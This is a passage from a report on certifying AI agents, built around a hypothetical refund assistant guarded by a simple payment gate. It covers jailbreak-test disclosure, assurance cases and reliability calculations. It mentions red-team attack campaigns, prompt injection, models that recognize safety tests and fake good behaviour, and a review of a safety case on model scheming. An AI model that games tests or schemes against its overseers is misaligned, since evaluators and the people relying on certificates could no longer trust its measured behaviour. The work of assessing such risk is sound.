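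A certifier could adopt a similar rule for robustness tests. The report might withhold the text of working jailbreaks, which attackers could copy, but state how many the testers found, how long they took to find and whether the developer had fixed them. This would give buyers most of the information they need without helping attackers much. The evaluator should also describe in general terms what the developer redacted, so that a redaction can't hide the existence of a failure.

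METR works with both companies, and few organizations have comparable experience. If METR overlooked a kind of attack, it might do so at both companies. AIUC warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence."

### Who is liable

AIUC says that the company using a certified agent remains accountable for it. If a certified refund assistant pays a thief, the retailer bears the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy covers it. Whether the retailer could recover money from a careless certifier depends on the certifier's contract and on local law.

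European courts considered a certifier's duties in the case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system before regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act if there were signs of a problem. French appeals courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, though the company maintained that PIP had deceived it.

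The case shows that certificates for procedures can mislead, because patients naturally assumed that somebody had checked the implants. It also shows that a certifier's liability depends partly on what it agreed to examine. If a certificate lists the version, the tests and the limits, it is easier to judge later whether the certifier did its work.

### False confidence, or a market for evidence

Critics worry that early certificates will make buyers less careful. Suppose certification leads a vendor to halve its assistant's failure rate, and a retailer using it then feels safe enough to raise the limit on automatic refunds from $100 to $1,000. If thieves always take the maximum, the retailer's expected loss rises fivefold. Marketing can encourage this mistake. Limebear says the tests of ElevenLabs' agents demonstrated "robustness for enterprise deployment," a much broader claim than the published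 figures support.

A certificate may also be weak evidence that a product is good enough. Suppose half the assistants on the market are good enough, and all of those pass the test. If 80 percent of the weak ones pass too, a certified assistant has a 56 percent chance of being good enough, only slightly above the original 50 percent. If only 10 percent of the weak ones pass, the chance is 91 percent. A buyer who sees only the products that passed can't tell what share of the weak ones passed.

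Supporters reply that buyers have little evidence of how robust a product is, so vendors gain little by making their products more robust. A certificate gives buyers a reason to ask for evidence and vendors a reason to pay for it. Britain's roadmap makes a similar case for assurance in general. Zeltser expects AIUC-1 to gain or lose credibility over several cycles, as buyers learn what to ask. He already advises them to request the latest quarterly results and check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC can also revise the standard each quarter, much faster than an international standards committee could.

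The supporters' argument is convincing if buyers can tell a strong test from a weak one. Currently, a vendor that commissions 60 independent attack campaigns earns the same AIUC-1 badge as one that runs a short automated scan, which costs less. If the certificate stated the number of campaigns, the attackers' hours and the number of successes, the first vendor could show buyers what its extra spending paid for.

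## Combining the evidence in one argued case

An issuer with a proof about the gate, thousands of test emails and a record of failed attacks still has to explain why together they justify a certificate. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

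An assurance case is structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that the refund assistant and its gate seldom pay a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. Smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence. One branch might claim that the gate blocks every refund above the price, supported by a proof about the code and a record that the retailer runs the same code. The writers of the case include an argument for why the smaller claims are enough. They also record the doubts they considered, such as whether the assistant could reach the payment system some other way, and how they answered each one.

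### Evidence instead of prescribed methods

Standards such as IEC 61508 recommend development methods. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) describes an alternative recommended by a National Research Council committee, in which developers show directly that their particular system has its critical properties. This approach is called goal-based or case-based certification, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had already adopted it for software. Jackson reports that Microsoft believed Common Criteria certification of its operating systems cost more than its own security measures and was far less effective.

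Jackson wants an outside certifier to be able to check a case with much less effort than it took to build. The case should also leave no gaps for the certifier to fill, so whoever builds it has to list every assumption they can't justify.

He also wants developers to state critical properties in terms of the real world. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, but they were sliding on water, and the aircraft overran the runway. The designers had used "the wheels are turning" as a substitute for "the aircraft is on the ground." The refund gate similarly relies on a warehouse record of a return, which doesn't guarantee that the customer sent back the right goods.

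### Closing the gaps in an argument

In many assurance cases, the smaller claims make the larger one plausible without proving it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter form in which the smaller claims must imply the larger one wherever possible. Suppose an issuer argues that the assistant resists attack because it resists jailbreaks and prompt injections. The conclusion follows only if there are no other kinds of attack. The issuer has to add that as a separate claim, which exposes the fact that nobody has checked for poisoned training data.

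Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure of the evidence's weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose a good assistant fails on 1 email in 10,000 and a bad one on 1 in 100. The good one has a 99.5 percent chance of passing 50 tests in a row and the bad one has a 60.5 percent chance, so 50 successes have a weight of only 0.24. For 300 successes, the chances are 97 and 4.9 percent, and the weight is 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades to exact numbers, but they want whoever writes the case to make this comparison.

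In this method, a defeater is a doubt that would break the argument. It may show that the evidence is too weak or be evidence that the claim is false. Whoever makes the argument must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about cyberattacks and concludes that the main claim fails if a significant doubt remains and nobody can reduce it. The method doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so the certificate's issuer has to set that threshold.

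### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

The certificate for the refund assistant must link what attackers did in a test to what they will cost the retailer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make this link for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans and daily repairs.

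Paid experts and bounty hunters try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Let E(r) be the time it takes to evade them for r requests, and Q the number of requests a novice would use per day without safeguards. The novice then needs

r/Q + E(r)

days to get as far as r/Q days would have taken with an unprotected model. The yearly risk is

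a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days, and f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and the difference must stay below a chosen threshold.

Suppose an attempt requires 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so the attempt takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the attempt takes 70 days. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 for 70 days, the safeguards prevent 90 percent of the successes.

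The weakest step is estimating how many people the extra days would deter. The testers measured the extra 50 days, but an expert guessed that one novice in 20 would persist for 70 days. If the share were one in five, the same safeguards would prevent only 60 percent of the successes. Experts also estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters," though they think it is generally better than no model.

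They also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month acts well before then. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for harm that happens quickly or needs few requests. Refund fraud meets both conditions, since a thief needs only one successful email.

One part of their evidence is already out of date. They argued in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety tests. Newer models often recognize tests, as UK AISI found in its simulations, so a developer would now have to treat that claim as open to doubt.

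### A fallible model behind a simple gate

The assistant and the gate give the retailer two chances to stop a forbidden refund, but an issuer can multiply their failure rates only if they fail independently. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, cite experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently. Suppose 1 percent of emails are confusing, and two language models each fail on a tenth of those and on no others, so each fails on 1 email in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent among the confusing emails, both fail on 1 email in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates.

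Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is correct. One part, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The other, B, is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in the way that matters. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random email, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both parts fail. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so

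P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step is valid because a flaw in B exists before the email arrives. An assessor who knows about the flaw learns nothing from it about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen email.

If the assistant requests a refund that the gate should block on 1 email in 100, and the gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw, the bound for ordinary use is

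0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 email in 100,000. An attacker doesn't send random emails, and one who discovers a flaw in the gate will write emails to exploit it. If the attacker can always deceive the model, p_A is 1, and the bound is only 0.001.

These figures describe uncertainty about whether the gate has a flaw, so the failures would not be spread evenly. On 500,000 emails a year, 0.00001 gives an average of five forbidden payments. But there is a 99.9 percent chance that the gate is sound and there are none, and a 0.1 percent chance that it is flawed and there could be about 5,000. If the gate is sound, an attacker's thousandth attempt fails just as the first did, so the 0.001 chance of a flaw covers any number of attempts, which a failure rate sampled from the model alone can't do.

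The issuer can't measure p_B by counting failures, because a single failure would prove the gate imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could justify values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for simple software with a formal proof, but they concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

A gate that works perfectly can still enforce a bad rule. In 1997 a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A refund gate could likewise refuse an honest customer because the carrier was slow to record a lost parcel, so the certificate below also limits wrongful refusals.

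### A completed certificate

The following certificate covers the assistant and the gate together. The figures are invented.

| Blank | Entry | Evidence | Assumption that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1: the gate's rules | The system pays no refund above the price, to a card other than the customer's, or without a recorded loss or return. | Proof about the gate's code | The assistant has no other route to the payment system. |
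| Property 2: the rest of the policy | The system pays no other refund that the policy of March 1 forbids, such as a full refund when the warehouse's note lists only one of two shirts. Judge: two auditors who see the records and the returned goods. | Test of the auditors on 300 planted failures, all of which they caught | Real failures are no harder to spot than the planted ones. |
| Property 3: service | The system pays valid claims. Same judge. | Audit of refusals | The policy is clear about who qualifies. |
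| Inputs covered: ordinary use | Emails in English, in the mix that customers sent from January to June. | Random sample of emails as they arrived | The mix stays the same. |
| Inputs covered: attack | Any email of up to 20,000 characters, including hidden text and attachments. | Code that rejects longer emails; attack tests that used all the permitted forms | Attackers can reach the assistant only by email. |
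| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Two experts with 40 hours and 1,000 emails, who know the policy, standing instructions and filters. They cannot read the weights or falsify records, including by returning the wrong goods. | Records of the testers' skills, access and hours | Real attackers are no better equipped. |
| Failure probability: ordinary use | Property 1: below 1 in 100,000 emails. Property 2: below 1 in 1,000 emails. Property 3: below 1 in 50 valid claims. | 3,100 emails, with 20 forbidden requests that the gate blocked and none that it would have paid; 1,000 valid claims, with 10 refusals; the two-channel formula | The tests are independent of one another. |
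| Failure probability: attack | Property 1: below 1 in 1,000 for any number of attempts, by any attacker who cannot alter the gate or the records. Property 2: below 1 in 20 campaigns. | Proof and outside review of the gate; 60 campaigns without a success | The proof describes the gate as it actually runs, and the campaigns do not all rely on the same ideas. |
| Statistical confidence | 95 percent for each sampled limit separately. The gate's 1 in 1,000 is a judgment. | Test plan fixed in advance | The issuer reports every test. |
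| Exact version | Model file with a recorded checksum; standing instructions 14; temperature 0.2; filters 6; serving software 9; gate 2. | Automatic comparison with the build records | The list includes everything that affects the result. |
| Conditions that end validity | Twelve months, or three for the attack limit on Property 2; any change outside an agreed plan; a new policy, language or country; a marked shift in the mail; a working attack. | Monitoring, drills and audits of paid refunds | Staff notice when one of these things happens. |

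The assistant made 20 forbidden requests in the test, so it would have failed under the certificate at the start of this report. The issuer can accept them here because the gate blocked all 20. With 20 failures in 3,100 emails, the upper limit for the assistant is just under 1 in 100, and multiplying by the gate's 0.001 gives the limit for Property 1. The sample is slightly larger than the usual 3,000 because the auditors might miss up to 1 percent of failures.

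The certificate has five sampled limits, including the one on the auditors' errors. Each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the issuer can be only 75 percent confident that all five are right. A buyer who needs more confidence would have to pay for more tests.

A general chatbot's provider could record the exact version and hire the same attackers, but it would have to leave several other lines blank. No written policy defines an acceptable answer to every question, so a judge has nothing definite to apply. People use a chatbot for anything from homework to medical advice, so no single mix of inputs represents every use. The answer itself can also do the harm, and a gate that blocks payments can't prevent that. The provider would therefore lose the only limit that holds for any number of attempts. It could still certify something narrower, such as resistance to a stated team of experts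 on a fixed list of questions about pathogens.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and may look mainly for evidence that it should. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review called the aircraft's safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that had missed the key dangers, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

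The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as authors. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of the criticism but accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Leveson's alternative would be hard to apply here, because there is little past experience with language models to base rules on. A more practical remedy is the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, in which a separate team argues that the system is not acceptable. That team needs only one strong objection to succeed. The retailer could pay the team for each gap it finds.

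Outside reviewers have shown that this kind of scrutiny can work. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers replied that severe harm can happen without stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The reviewers also found that the case did not define severe harm, describe the system in enough detail or justify how long it would stay valid. These problems matter to anyone relying on the case, though nobody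 knows how many others the reviewers missed.

Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue, just before release, that tests found nothing wrong. They want developers to build the case from the start and let it shape the design. A retailer that did this might discover that it couldn't support its claim about payments without a gate while one was still easy to add.

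### Shared causes and false precision

Multiplying two small numbers can hide a cause that makes both parts fail. The assistant and the gate both trust the warehouse, so a wrong entry can deceive them together. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C for shared causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

If wrong entries lead to a forbidden refund on 1 email in 5,000, C is 0.0002 and the total is 0.00021, which is 21 times the product alone. The retailer would then gain more from better checks in the warehouse than from a better model. The example certificate therefore limits Property 1 to what the records show. Wrong records count under Property 2, which the auditors test against the goods themselves.

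An assessor can easily set C too low, because C covers causes that nobody has thought of. British nuclear guidance therefore recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for shared causes, however good the evidence looks.

Numbers can also make a weak argument look precise. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on quantified risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about its seals. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite this example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and no longer recommend, as a general method, multiplying the confidence in each claim to get confidence in the whole argument. With twenty independent claims at 95 percent confidence each, the result would be only 36 percent, whatever the claims were. Bloomfield and Rushby now check the logic first, then answer the doubts, and then estimate confidence.

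They also describe a way to include the chance that the whole argument is wrong. If P is the probability that it is right, the overall risk is

P × (risk if it is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the issuer is 95 percent sure of the argument for the gate, which puts the risk at 0.00001 per email. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because the assistant has another route to the payment system, the gate offers no protection and the risk is 0.01. The overall risk is then about 0.00051, or 51 times the figure in the certificate. Raising confidence in the argument to 99 percent would reduce the overall risk to about 0.00011 without any change to the assistant or the gate.
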